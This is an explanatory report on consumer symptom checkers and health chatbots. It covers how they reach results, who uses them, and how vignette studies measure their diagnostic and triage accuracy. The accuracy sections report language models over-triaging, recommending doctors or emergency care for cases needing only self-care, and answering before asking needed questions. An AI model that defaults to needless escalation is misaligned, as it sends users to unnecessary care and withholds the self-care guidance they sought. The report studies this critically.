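# Symptom checkers and health chatbots: how the public uses them and how their results should be explained

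## What symptom checkers are and who uses them

A symptom checker is an app, website or chatbot that members of the public use to assess symptoms. The user enters symptoms, such as a rash and a fever since yesterday, and gets a list of possible causes and advice on whether to see a doctor. Symptom checkers come in two types. A question-based app, such as Ada from the Berlin company Ada Health, asks prepared questions and computes its result from a medical knowledge base. A health chatbot runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and converses in free text. A few health chatbots are made only for health, but most are general chatbots that serve as symptom checkers when people ask them about a symptom such as a stomach ache.

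Symptom checkers differ from search engines, which return pages written for a general reader, and from telehealth services, which connect people with a clinician. A symptom checker's list of possible causes is not a diagnosis, which a clinician makes after questioning and examining the patient, and often after tests.

### Possible causes and what to do about them

According to Miller, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) in *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, a symptom checker suggests what the user's problem might be, what level of care would suit it, and often how quickly to act. The possible causes are called suggested conditions, and the advice on whether, how soon and where to seek care is called triage advice. Triage was originally done in hospitals. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a study of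 emergency patients, defines it as assessing a patient's risk of getting worse and using that risk to decide who gets care first. A nurse or physician normally does this soon after the patient arrives, whereas a symptom checker attempts it before any professional has seen the patient.

A symptom checker can give the right triage advice even when it suggests the wrong condition. Severe chest pain, for example, may come from a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, a spasm of the gullet or a panic attack. Nobody can reliably tell these apart from a description typed at home, because that takes a heart tracing, blood tests and perhaps a scan. But the person needs an ambulance whatever the cause. A tool that lists gullet spasm first and tells the user to call an ambulance is therefore giving the right advice, though it may well have the cause wrong. If a tool correctly lists heart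 attack first but recommends an appointment later in the week, the user could die.

Symptom checkers rank possible conditions by likelihood, but their triage advice also has to account for the danger of waiting. If a tool gives a strained muscle an 80% chance and a heart attack 5%, it should list the strain first but base its advice on the heart attack risk. The right advice can also differ between people with the same condition. A fit thirty-year-old with influenza can usually stay in bed, while someone having chemotherapy should ring a doctor that day.

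### How a question-based app reaches its result

Ada is the best documented of the question-based apps, though much of the documentation comes from the company. Miller and colleagues, who include Ada staff, write that an assessment starts with basic facts such as age, sex, and whether the user smokes or has diabetes. The user then names the most troubling symptom, and the app asks a series of questions, choosing each one based on all the answers so far.

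The questions draw on a knowledge base that doctors built from the medical literature. It is a set of disease models, each of which links a condition to its symptoms and findings. Ada says it now covers more than 10,000 symptoms and attributes and over 3,600 conditions, with a probability for how strongly each symptom is associated with various conditions. Epidemiological data on how common diseases are in a population provide each condition's starting probability, before the user reports anything.

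The app then revises these chances with every answer. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a symptom is in people with a disease as in people without it. For example, a person might have a 2% chance of having a disease before the symptom is considered, and the symptom might be five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The starting odds are 2 to 98. Multiplying them by five gives odds of 10 to 98, which is a chance of 10 in 108, or about 9%.

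Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease and 980 do not. If half of those with the disease and a tenth of the others have the symptom, then 10 people with the disease and 98 without it report the symptom. A user who reports it therefore has about a 9% chance of having the disease. That is more than four times the original 2%, but the disease is still unlikely because so many more people don't have it. If the user had answered no, the chance would have dropped to about 1%, because 10 people with the disease and 882 without it lack the symptom.

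A second symptom with the same ratio of five would raise the probability from 9% to about 34%, but only if the two symptoms occur independently, both among people with the illness and among people without it. Often they don't. Fever and chills, for example, tend to occur together, so an app that gave each its full weight would count the same evidence twice. Ada therefore uses a Bayesian network, a map of conditions and symptoms that records which are related and how strongly. Calculating exact probabilities across a network of that size is impractical, so the program approximates them.

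The app picks its next question using information theory, the mathematics of how much an answer reduces uncertainty. It favors questions that would separate the leading candidate conditions over those that nearly every user would answer the same way. The designers also had to decide when the app should stop asking, since more questions sharpen the estimate but tire the user. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, the user then sees one to five suggested conditions and a recommendation on urgency. *Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology* reports that Ada's summary also lists the symptoms the user has, does not have and is unsure about, and gives a probability for each suggested condition.

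Other question-based apps are much simpler. Rheport, a German service for rheumatology, gives every user the same questionnaire and adds up a weighted score. *Accuracy, patient-perceived usability, and acceptance of two symptom checkers (Ada and Rheport)* explains that a score of 1.0 or more marks a probable inflammatory rheumatic disease, and that clinics use the result to decide which new patients to see first. People wrote the medical content of both Ada and Rheport in advance, so neither can suggest a condition that its makers left out, but an engineer can in principle trace which answers moved a condition up the list.

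### How a health chatbot reaches its result

Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment of a word. What it learns about medicine is spread across billions of numerical settings, not stored as a list of diseases and starting chances. When a user types a message, the program processes the whole conversation, together with any instructions from the company that runs it, and computes which fragment is likely to come next. It adds a fragment to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Many current chatbots also produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, search the web or read medical records that the user has connected, all of which adds to the text they process. So when a chatbot calls a headache "most likely" due to tension, the phrase does not necessarily reflect a calculation like Ada's.

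A model trained only to predict text would give poor medical advice, so developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its own work of this kind in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). By June 2026, more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 example answers. They mark where an answer misses context, sounds too confident or should send the person to a doctor, and the company turns their comments into rubrics, lists of what a good answer must contain. Researchers then grade new models against the rubrics, including on whether they ask for missing information.

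That quality matters because the user normally leads a conversation with a chatbot, deciding what to mention, what to ask and when to stop. A question-based app conducts an interview, so the user can hardly avoid a question about smoking. Leading the conversation lets people use their own words, correct a misunderstanding and ask what a term means, but it also makes the medical history depend on someone who may not know which facts matter. Tanatarova (2026) interviewed a Florida physician for the Newsweek article *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*. The physician imagines a person who types that they are tired all the time and asks which supplements help. The chatbot would probably list iron, B12 and vitamin D, which answers the wrong question, and might not suggest thyroid disease, anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression as possible causes.

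The physician's example is hypothetical, but a large experiment found something similar. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot that ran on the company's Gemini model. One version was user-led: it only responded to what the user brought up, which the researchers call the default of most consumer chatbots. The other four asked for more information before listing possible causes. Some used a doctor's standard history questions (when did it start, where is it, what makes it worse), and others used questions the model chose itself. These four versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, judged against the diagnoses participants reported from their own clinicians. The model's own questions worked about as well as the standard ones, so the improvement seems to come from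 interviewing the user at all, whichever questions are used. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models may ask more questions without being told to.

Chatbots still often give advice before they ask questions. For *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026. The answer began with advice to sit down and sip water, followed by a long list of signs that call for an ambulance and then common harmless causes. Only at the very end did it ask whether the room was spinning and whether the user could walk steadily. Each part was sensible, but with so little information the right next step was to ask, and a dizzy reader had to get through three paragraphs to find the questions. Hua and colleagues also tested 11 models on staged cases, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and practical. When the correct response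 was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of their answers.

### From web search to ChatGPT Health

People looked up their symptoms long before symptom checkers existed. Miller and colleagues (2020) cite a finding that about two-thirds of patients had searched online before a doctor's visit, a habit nicknamed "Dr Google". A search engine cannot ask follow-up questions or assess how urgent a particular case is, so developers built question-based apps to do both. Ada Health launched its symptom checker for the public in 2016, using an algorithm it had first developed to help clinicians recognise rare diseases. The Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service also offered their own tools. Ada's *Check your symptoms now* reports over 41 million completed assessments so far.

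General chatbots then overtook the specialised apps, although nobody had designed them for this purpose. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and people asked it about their health along with everything else. Technology companies responded with dedicated health products. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and wellness apps, so that answers would take account of their test results and history (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). It opened the space to a small group of early users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and said it was meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Amazon's clinic chain One Medical released an assistant called Health AI the same month (eMarketer, *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights*). Microsoft presented Copilot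 Health in March, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than 230 physicians from 24 countries had contributed to its safety and clinical review.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's separate health space to all adult users in the United States on 23 July. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside that space, for example while planning dinner. The company now lets ordinary ChatGPT conversations draw on connected records too, with the user's permission. A test of "ChatGPT Health" from early 2026 and a test of "ChatGPT" from the autumn may therefore concern much the same product, or very different ones, depending on the underlying model. For free users alone, that model changed from GPT-5.3 Instant in March to GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

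### How many people use them for symptoms

By OpenAI's own count, the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health each week rose from over 230 million in January 2026 to more than 300 million in July. The count includes people who want to understand an insurance policy, plan a diet or prepare for an appointment, so it does not show how many use ChatGPT to check symptoms.

Surveys distinguish better between these purposes. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in late February and early March. In the past year, 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health, and 27% had used it to look up symptoms or general information about physical conditions. The second figure still combines people who have symptoms with people who are only curious about a condition. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked about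 symptoms separately in a June survey of 3,488 adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% ever use chatbots for health and 25% use them to figure out what is causing symptoms. The detailed results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) put the share looking for the cause of symptoms higher, at 50%, because they count only chatbot users.

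Fewer people use chatbots to decide whether to seek care than to find out what condition they might have. In Pew's survey, 15% of adults used a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and KFF's figure for physical health was 16%. The similar results are reassuring because the two organisations worded their questions differently and asked about different periods. Triage advice matters more than suggested conditions, however, for getting someone with a serious illness care in time.

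The share for symptoms is lower again in records of actual conversations. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026, about 22% of them from the United States. Over 40% were about general information. Nearly one in five concerned somebody's own symptoms, test results or condition, and eMarketer's breakdown of the same analysis puts symptom questions at 11% and questions about conditions and care at 8%. About a third of the symptom questions were about new or unexpected symptoms and another 15% were about recurring ones. Much of the rest concerned lab results, side effects and infant development.

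Some questions that seem general, however, are about the user's own symptoms. A person who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may just be curious or may be taking it and feeling sick. The classifier that Costa-Gomes and colleagues used counts such questions as general information, so they regard their figure for personal use as a lower bound. They also work for Microsoft, which sells the product, so their interpretation of the data calls for some caution, though nobody outside the company could have assembled the data.

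The best evidence from outside the United States comes from donated chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete records, which contained 15,555 health conversations. The share of all conversations that were about health ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. Questions about symptoms and health concerns made up 15% to 18% of the health conversations, somewhat more than on Copilot under the same set of categories. The two studies identified health conversations differently, which may explain part of the difference. The participants were recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, so they are not representative of their countries.

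Some people use these tools on behalf of someone else. On Copilot, one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned another person, such as a child, partner or ageing parent. In Nigeria, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of women's conversations about health concerned a dependant, compared with 1% of men's. They found no such difference in India.

### Who they are and why they ask

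Americans who use chatbots for health are younger, better educated and richer than average. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use them, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. Use was also higher among college graduates (44%) than among people with no education beyond high school (23%), and higher among people with upper incomes (48%) than among those with lower incomes (28%). Younger people were also more willing to use question-based apps. Miller and colleagues cite a survey of over 1,000 London residents in which more than 70% of people under 40 would use a trusted symptom checker before seeking a doctor's advice, compared with 34% of those over 70.

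Speed is the most common reason people give for using AI for health. KFF found that 65% of those who had done so named quick information as a major reason, while 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. Costa-Gomes and colleagues saw questions about symptoms and emotional health rise in the evening and at night. This may be because surgeries are shut, though people also have more time to worry then.

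A smaller group uses chatbots because of cost or poor access to care. Among KFF's users, 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Users were 32% of adults, so those who cited cost were about 6% of all adults. Cost was cited by 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, and the lack of a provider or an appointment by 38% of users under 30. Pew found that richer people use chatbots for health more, while in KFF's survey poorer users were more likely to do so because they could not pay for a doctor. These findings are compatible because well-off graduates mostly use chatbots for convenience before seeing a doctor, while some poorer users use them instead of seeing one.

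Few people seem to have stopped consulting doctors. In KFF's poll, 80% had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% had used a search engine. Search results now often begin with an AI-generated summary, so some people get a chatbot-like answer without asking for one. Using a chatbot does not imply approval of AI in healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) draws on the same June survey in which a quarter of adults said they took their symptoms to a chatbot. In that survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Perhaps people see asking a chatbot as doing their own research and a clinic's use of AI as a decision about them.

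### The argument for consulting a symptom checker

The hope behind all these products is that patients who consult them will make better decisions, because the tools contain more medical knowledge than the patients have. Breda and colleagues write that wider access to medical reasoning could improve care, partly by helping people to assess themselves.

The starting point is plausible enough. Few patients could name five causes of chest pain, let alone rank them. But the conclusion is about the patient's decision, and knowledge in the tool reaches that decision only if three further things are true:

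1. The tool is accurate, in its suggested conditions and in its triage advice.
2. The patient gives the tool the information it needs.
3. The patient follows the tool's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

An accurate symptom checker can still fail to help if users give it incomplete information or don't follow its advice. A man with chest pain may mention only that he has been lifting boxes, and not that the pain has spread to his left arm, so even an excellent tool could reasonably suggest a strained muscle. A mother asking about her baby can report a temperature but not where the baby feels pain. And if the man does report everything the tool needs and it advises an ambulance, he may still decide to wait until morning.

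A symptom checker should be judged against what the user would otherwise have done, which varies from person to person. A mediocre tool can easily harm someone who would have seen a doctor the next day if it leads them to put off the visit. The same tool might be an improvement for someone who has no doctor and can't afford one, since their alternative may be a search engine or a guess. But that person is also the least likely to have anyone who can catch a mistake.

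Rejecting wrong advice is the hardest thing the argument requires patients to do. They need some medical knowledge to notice that a tool's assessment is wrong, and they usually consulted the tool because they lack that knowledge.

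## Diagnostic accuracy and triage accuracy

The tool's accuracy is the easiest of the three conditions to test because researchers can do it without patients. They usually enter vignettes (short written patient cases with an agreed right answer) and count how often the tool's output matches that answer. But the same outputs can produce very different percentages, depending on what the researchers count and what they divide it by.

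### What the measures count

Four fractions cover most of what studies report:

- Top-k accuracy = cases with the right condition among the first k suggestions ÷ all cases tested
- Triage accuracy = cases in which the advice matches the agreed level of urgency ÷ all cases tested
- Under-triage rate = cases in which the advice is less urgent than the agreed level ÷ all cases tested
- Over-triage rate = cases in which the advice is more urgent than the agreed level ÷ all cases tested

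Top-1 accuracy counts only the first suggestion. If a person with migraine gets the list "tension headache, migraine, sinusitis", the case counts as wrong for top-1 accuracy but right for top-3 accuracy, which includes the first three suggestions. Accuracy never falls as more suggestions are counted, so a tool that lists twenty conditions may have excellent top-20 accuracy and still leave the user with little idea of what is wrong.

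A symptom checker's good average accuracy is also weak evidence of its accuracy for any one disease. In *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers*, Nishibayashi, Kanazawa and Yamada (2025), who work for the maker of the Ubie symptom checker, looked at how often a tool lists a disease when the patient has it. They estimate that measuring this to within about five percentage points requires more than 100 vignettes per disease. One published set they examined had 400 vignettes covering 254 diseases, with no more than five for any one disease.

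If a tool gives advice in every case, its triage accuracy, over-triage rate and under-triage rate add up to 100% when each is a share of all cases, but many studies use other denominators for the errors. If a tool under-triages 2 of the 5 emergencies in a set of 100 cases, those errors are 2% of all cases but 40% of emergencies. Some researchers report over-triage as a share of all errors, which measures the direction of a tool's mistakes but not how many it makes. The choice of test cases also affects the error rates. A tool cannot over-triage an emergency or under-triage a case that needs only self-care, so a test made up of emergencies would show no over-triage even for a tool that sent everyone to hospital.

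### How the mix of cases changes the score

Suppose a tool gives the right triage advice for 90% of emergencies, 80% of cases that need an ordinary doctor's visit and 20% of self-care cases. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores the plain average, 63%. But people who consult a symptom checker at home seldom have an emergency and often have something minor. If the mix is 5% emergencies, 45% doctor's visits and 50% self-care, the sum is:

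0.05 × 90% + 0.45 × 80% + 0.50 × 20% = 50.5%

The tool's score has dropped 13 points, although the tool itself has not changed. A second tool that is right on 70% of emergencies, 60% of doctor's visits and 60% of self-care cases also scores 63% on the equal mix. On the mix from home it scores 60.5%, ten points more than the first tool, but it misses three times as many emergencies. A buyer would need the accuracy at each level of urgency to see this, because neither overall score shows it.

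### The 2015 audit and the studies that copied it

Semigran and colleagues published the first systematic audit of symptom checkers in 2015. They took 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources: 15 emergencies, 15 cases for a doctor's visit and 15 for self-care. Two doctors set the right level of urgency for each case, and a researcher typed the cases into 23 apps. Kopka and Feufel (2026) report in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* that most later studies used the same procedure, some with small changes.

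The apps' top-1 accuracy averaged 34% and ranged from 5% to 50% across apps. Their triage accuracy averaged 57% and ranged from 33% to 78%. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) gives their triage accuracy as 80% for emergencies and 55% for non-emergencies. Since there were equal numbers of emergency, non-emergency and self-care cases, an overall accuracy of 57% means that the apps got only about a third of the self-care cases right. Four of the 23 apps could not get any self-care cases right because their makers had designed them to always recommend professional help.

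Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, entered the same 45 vignettes into 22 apps in 2020. Median triage accuracy was 55.8%, no better than the 59.1% found in 2015. The mix of errors had also become more dangerous. In 2015 the apps made almost three over-triage errors for every under-triage error, but by 2020 the two were nearly equal. The apps missed more than 40% of emergencies in 2020.

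Reviews of symptom checker studies have found that accuracy varies widely. Wallace and colleagues reviewed ten studies, in which average top-1 accuracy (the correct condition listed first) ranged from 19% to 38%, top-3 accuracy from 33% to 58%, and triage accuracy from 49% to 90%. In *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, Riboli-Sasco and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 studies and judged triage accuracy inadequate in 9 of the 13 that measured it. Results can depend as much on a study's vignettes and methods as on the app. For example, Symptomate, a question-based app, listed the correct condition first in 18% of cases in one study and 61% in another.

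The 90% at the upper end of the triage range is doubtful. It comes from a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues with 200 vignettes, but *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives the apps' average accuracy in that study as 25.9%. Gilbert and colleagues reported both exact matches and the safety of the advice, a looser measure that also accepts advice more cautious than necessary. The higher figure is probably the safety score, which would mean that the same set of results has been cited as both one of the best and one of the worst.

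### Apps, language models and laypeople on the same cases

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel reviewed 19 studies. Triage accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual apps, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The groups were mostly tested on different cases, so these ranges can't show which group is more accurate. Only one of the 19 studies tested all three groups on the same set of cases.

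For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), Kopka, Napierala and colleagues wanted cases in the words of people who were deciding whether to see a doctor. They collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer questions, and drew posts at random until they had 45 that matched the kinds of symptoms people usually enter into symptom checkers. They left out posts that were too short to judge, that depended on a photograph, or whose writer had already seen a doctor about the problem. They corrected typing errors and added metric units but otherwise kept the wording. Two doctors then set the right level of urgency for each case.

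In October 2023, 198 American laypeople each judged 20 of the 45 cases, with a small bonus for every right answer. Two students entered all 45 into 12 apps, including Ada, Drugs.com and NHS 111. The team also gave the cases to five language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows the score of a tool that always answers "see a doctor, but not urgently".

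| Right triage advice | Laypeople | Apps | Language models | Always "see a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies (2 cases) | 78.6% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Doctor's visits (30 cases) | 73.2% | 76.4% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Self-care (13 cases) | 34.6% | 46.8% | 6.2% | 0% |
| All 45 cases | 62.4% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

The language models were about as accurate as advising everyone to see a doctor. They almost never recommended staying at home, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly because two-thirds of the cases called for a doctor's visit. The apps' 67.8% is more meaningful because they correctly identified some of the self-care cases. However, it overstates the accuracy a real user would get, because Kopka and colleagues counted an app as right if either student got the right answer from it, and a real user has only one attempt. The emergency row is based on two cases, too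 few to draw a conclusion about any of the groups.

The same study contains a real example of the case-mix effect. The language models scored 57.8% on Semigran's vignettes, which are split equally among three triage levels, and ten points higher on the Reddit cases. The different mix explains nearly all of that gain, since applying the models' accuracy at each level on Semigran's vignettes to the Reddit mix gives 67%. The higher score is therefore little evidence that the models handle patients' own words better. The apps, however, were more accurate on the Reddit cases at every level. Their ranking also changed, with NHS 111 rising from eighth to joint first and Drugs.com falling from first to joint seventh.

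### Tests of newer models

Results from a 2023 model are a poor guide to how a current one performs. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on the same 45 Reddit cases, ten times each, between January 2025 and January 2026. Accuracy did not rise with newer releases. The most accurate model, at 74%, was o1-mini, one of the older models tested.

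The newest model, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, was wrong in 217 of its 450 answers, and 216 of those errors were too urgent. Only 130 answers were about self-care cases, so at least 86 of the errors advised emergency care for someone who needed an ordinary appointment. The model recognised both emergencies every time, but its overall accuracy was 52%, well below the score it would have got by answering "see a doctor" in every case. The model o4-mini-high was the best at self-care, with 48% right, but it also advised staying at home in about 14% of its answers on cases that needed a clinician. It was also right on some attempts and wrong on others in 20 of the 45 cases, so someone who asks once can't tell whether the answer they got is right.

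Results look much better when the only question is whether a case is an emergency. In July 2026, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on vignettes written for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026). The three models identified 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly recommended emergency care for 12% to 28% of the other cases.

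Yamin and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, also asked each model separately how likely the patient was to need emergency care. They scored how well these estimates ranked the cases using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.95 to 0.99, partly because the main analysis left out 384 of the 960 cases, in which the doctors were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. In a larger set that counted such cases as emergencies, the scores were 0.88 to 0.94. Current models are evidently good at telling which written cases are more dangerous. How often they recommend emergency care depends mostly on how likely an emergency must be before they recommend it.

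CARE-BENCH, the set of staged cases from August 2026, is harder because the models must also recognise when they have too little information. With a short instruction to be brief and safe, the 11 models were right in 58% of all stages on average. The average was 74% when Hua and colleagues scored only the last stage, when the patient has given all the information. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86% at that stage and GPT-5.5 reached 81%. The extra information explains only part of the gain, because a question is the correct response in fewer of the final stages.

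Across all stages, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the cases where it should have asked a question or advised self-care. Gemini Pro's rate of needless recommendations was only 15%, but it failed to make 64% of the necessary ones. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the cases and classified every model's answers. Two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of its classifications in a sample, so the broad pattern is probably sound, but small differences between models mean little.

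### What vignettes leave out

One of Semigran's vignettes, about a man with a painful, swollen eye, mentions tenderness and redness "on the midline of the lower eyelid near the lid margin" and adds that the rest of the examination was normal. A clinician who already knew the diagnosis wrote the vignette and chose the details that point to it, in language no one would type into a phone. Kopka and Feufel list this among the main faults of vignette studies, along with cases for which nobody would consult a symptom checker and a different mix of urgency levels from that among real users.

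A vignette also lacks answers to questions its author didn't foresee. If an app asks whether the pain gets worse after meals and the vignette doesn't say, the person entering the case must guess, skip the question or choose "not sure". Clinicians tend to fill the gap from experience. In the Reddit study, even two students following the same procedure got different results. Over-triage made up 53% of the apps' errors when one entered the cases and 74% when the other did.

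Researchers also have to decide the correct answer for each case. In most studies, two or more doctors judge each case separately and settle their differences by discussion, but some researchers have relied on a single triage nurse or on their own opinion. The correct answer can also vary by country. Ceney and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, based their answers on British guidance and noted that tools from other countries may follow different rules. An app can therefore be marked wrong for advice that would be correct in the country where it was developed.

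### What the SCARF framework asks for

To address these faults, Kopka and Feufel published the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF) in January 2026. Under SCARF, researchers should first state which decision and which users they want to draw conclusions about. They should then collect real patients' cases in the same proportions as they occur among those users, and have two panels of doctors agree on the right answers. After testing the vignettes on a few tools, they should remove any on which generally good tools do no better than bad ones. At least 45 vignettes should remain.

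In a vignette test, at least two people enter each case into the tool under a written protocol, choosing "not sure" when the vignette doesn't give the answer. The advice most of them receive counts as the tool's answer, though this rule cannot settle a disagreement between only two people. The report should give overall accuracy, accuracy at each level of urgency, how often the advice was at least as urgent as necessary, the share of errors that were over-triage, and how many cases the tool answered. Because a vignette test measures only the tool, one that does well should next be tested in a study with users and then in a clinical trial.

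The framework fixes many problems, but it requires a realistic mix of cases and a minimum of only 45, so a test set can meet both requirements with very few emergencies. The Reddit set has two emergencies, so a tool that gets both right has an emergency accuracy of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 100%.

Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, calculated how large a realistic study would have to be. They assume that 0.5% of the problems people bring to a symptom checker are acute and life-threatening, and that the tool classifies 90% of these correctly. To estimate that 90% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 310 such cases, and therefore 62,000 episodes of illness (310 ÷ 0.005). They would have to recruit people before they fell ill, follow every episode, including those that never led to a doctor's visit, and have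 a panel decide afterwards what care had been appropriate. In each of the two earlier studies that recruited from the general population, researchers checked the outcome for fewer than 200 people.

An easier way to correct at least the overall accuracy figure is to include plenty of emergencies, measure accuracy at each level of urgency, and then weight the levels by how common they really are. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which draws on all contacts with Germany's on-call medical service, weights each vignette by the number of similar patients it represents, and makes sure that rare emergencies are included. However, people who ring an on-call service already think they need help, so the weights would not fit everyone who opens an app at home.

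### Real patients in a Swiss emergency centre

In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024) tested SMASS pathfinder, a question-based app, with real patients at the cantonal hospital in Baden, Switzerland. From November 2019 to May 2020, they asked 2,543 adults who had come to the emergency department or walk-in clinic to enter their own complaints into the app on a tablet. Meer founded and runs the company that makes the app, though an independent statistician analysed the data and none of the company's employees helped run the trial.

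Three panels of doctors judged the app's advice in turn. One doctor from the first panel read each patient's report and marked a range of acceptable urgency. By that standard, the app under-triaged 210 patients (8.3%) and over-triaged 450 (17.7%). Two more doctors then reviewed the 210 cases, and both agreed that the app had under-triaged the patient in only 50. Finally, five doctors considered whether the advice in those 50 cases had probably put the patient's life or health at risk. A majority thought it had in four cases (0.16% of all patients), but they were never unanimous.

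This result is much better than the vignette studies suggest, and the patients entered their own symptoms. Still, the app told 91% of them to see a doctor or go to hospital within a day, and only 3% to look after themselves. That may well have been right for people who were already at a hospital, but it doesn't show how the app would do with people at home, most of whom don't need care that urgently.

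The first two panels also saw only the app's summary. If a patient never mentioned a crucial symptom and the app never asked about it, those doctors could not have known, and the case would not have reached the final panel, which saw the hospital's records. The 0.16% figure therefore captures mistakes in judging what patients reported better than it captures mistakes caused by missing information.

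Three out of four under-triage verdicts were not upheld when another panel reviewed the cases, so the results of a study with a single judge may reflect that judge's opinions as much as the tool's performance. Meer and colleagues cite a German emergency department study of another app with a similar under-triage rate, 8.9%, in which 5.3% of 378 patients were potentially at risk. That study did not account for differences between raters, which could explain part of the gap.

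### Choosing the comparator

Doctors are clearly better than the older apps at naming the condition. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison on Semigran's vignettes in which doctors put the right diagnosis first in 72% of cases and the apps in 34%. The right diagnosis was in the top three in 84% of cases for doctors and 51% for the apps. Doctors are the right standard for a product that claims to replace a consultation, or for a user who would otherwise have had one. But a vignette removes most of a doctor's advantage, because a doctor in a surgery can ask another question, press on the abdomen and notice that the patient looks grey.

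Telephone triage nurses are a closer comparison for symptom checkers, because they can't examine the caller either. Meer and colleagues cite a review in which telephone triage was safe in 46% to 97% of cases, and other studies in which over-triage ranged from 12% to 57%. The Swiss app's over-triage rate of 17.7% is near the lower end of that range, though the patients were different.

Researchers can also bias such a comparison by their choice of cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) reports 91% accuracy for a symptom checker on real cases that health services had once triaged wrongly. That is impressive on hard cases, but it doesn't show that the tool is more accurate than the staff, because the study didn't count cases that the staff triaged correctly and the tool would have got wrong.

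For most people at home, the alternative to a symptom checker or chatbot is a web search or their own judgement. A search engine does not give a single piece of triage advice that can be marked right or wrong, so a fair test would have to compare what people decide after searching with what they decide after using the tool.

Schmieding and colleagues found that a few apps beat laypeople relying on their own judgement at recognising either emergencies or cases where self-care was enough, but none did both. In the Reddit study, the apps beat laypeople by about five points overall. Laypeople were weakest on self-care cases, most of which they sent to a doctor. A tool could therefore help them most by telling them when they can safely stay at home, which is the advice language models have so far been worst at giving.

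However, those laypeople were healthy and were judging a stranger's symptoms on a screen for a bonus of two cents a case. Someone in pain may judge their own symptoms less accurately, but may also know things about their body that no vignette includes.

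## Missed emergencies and false alarms

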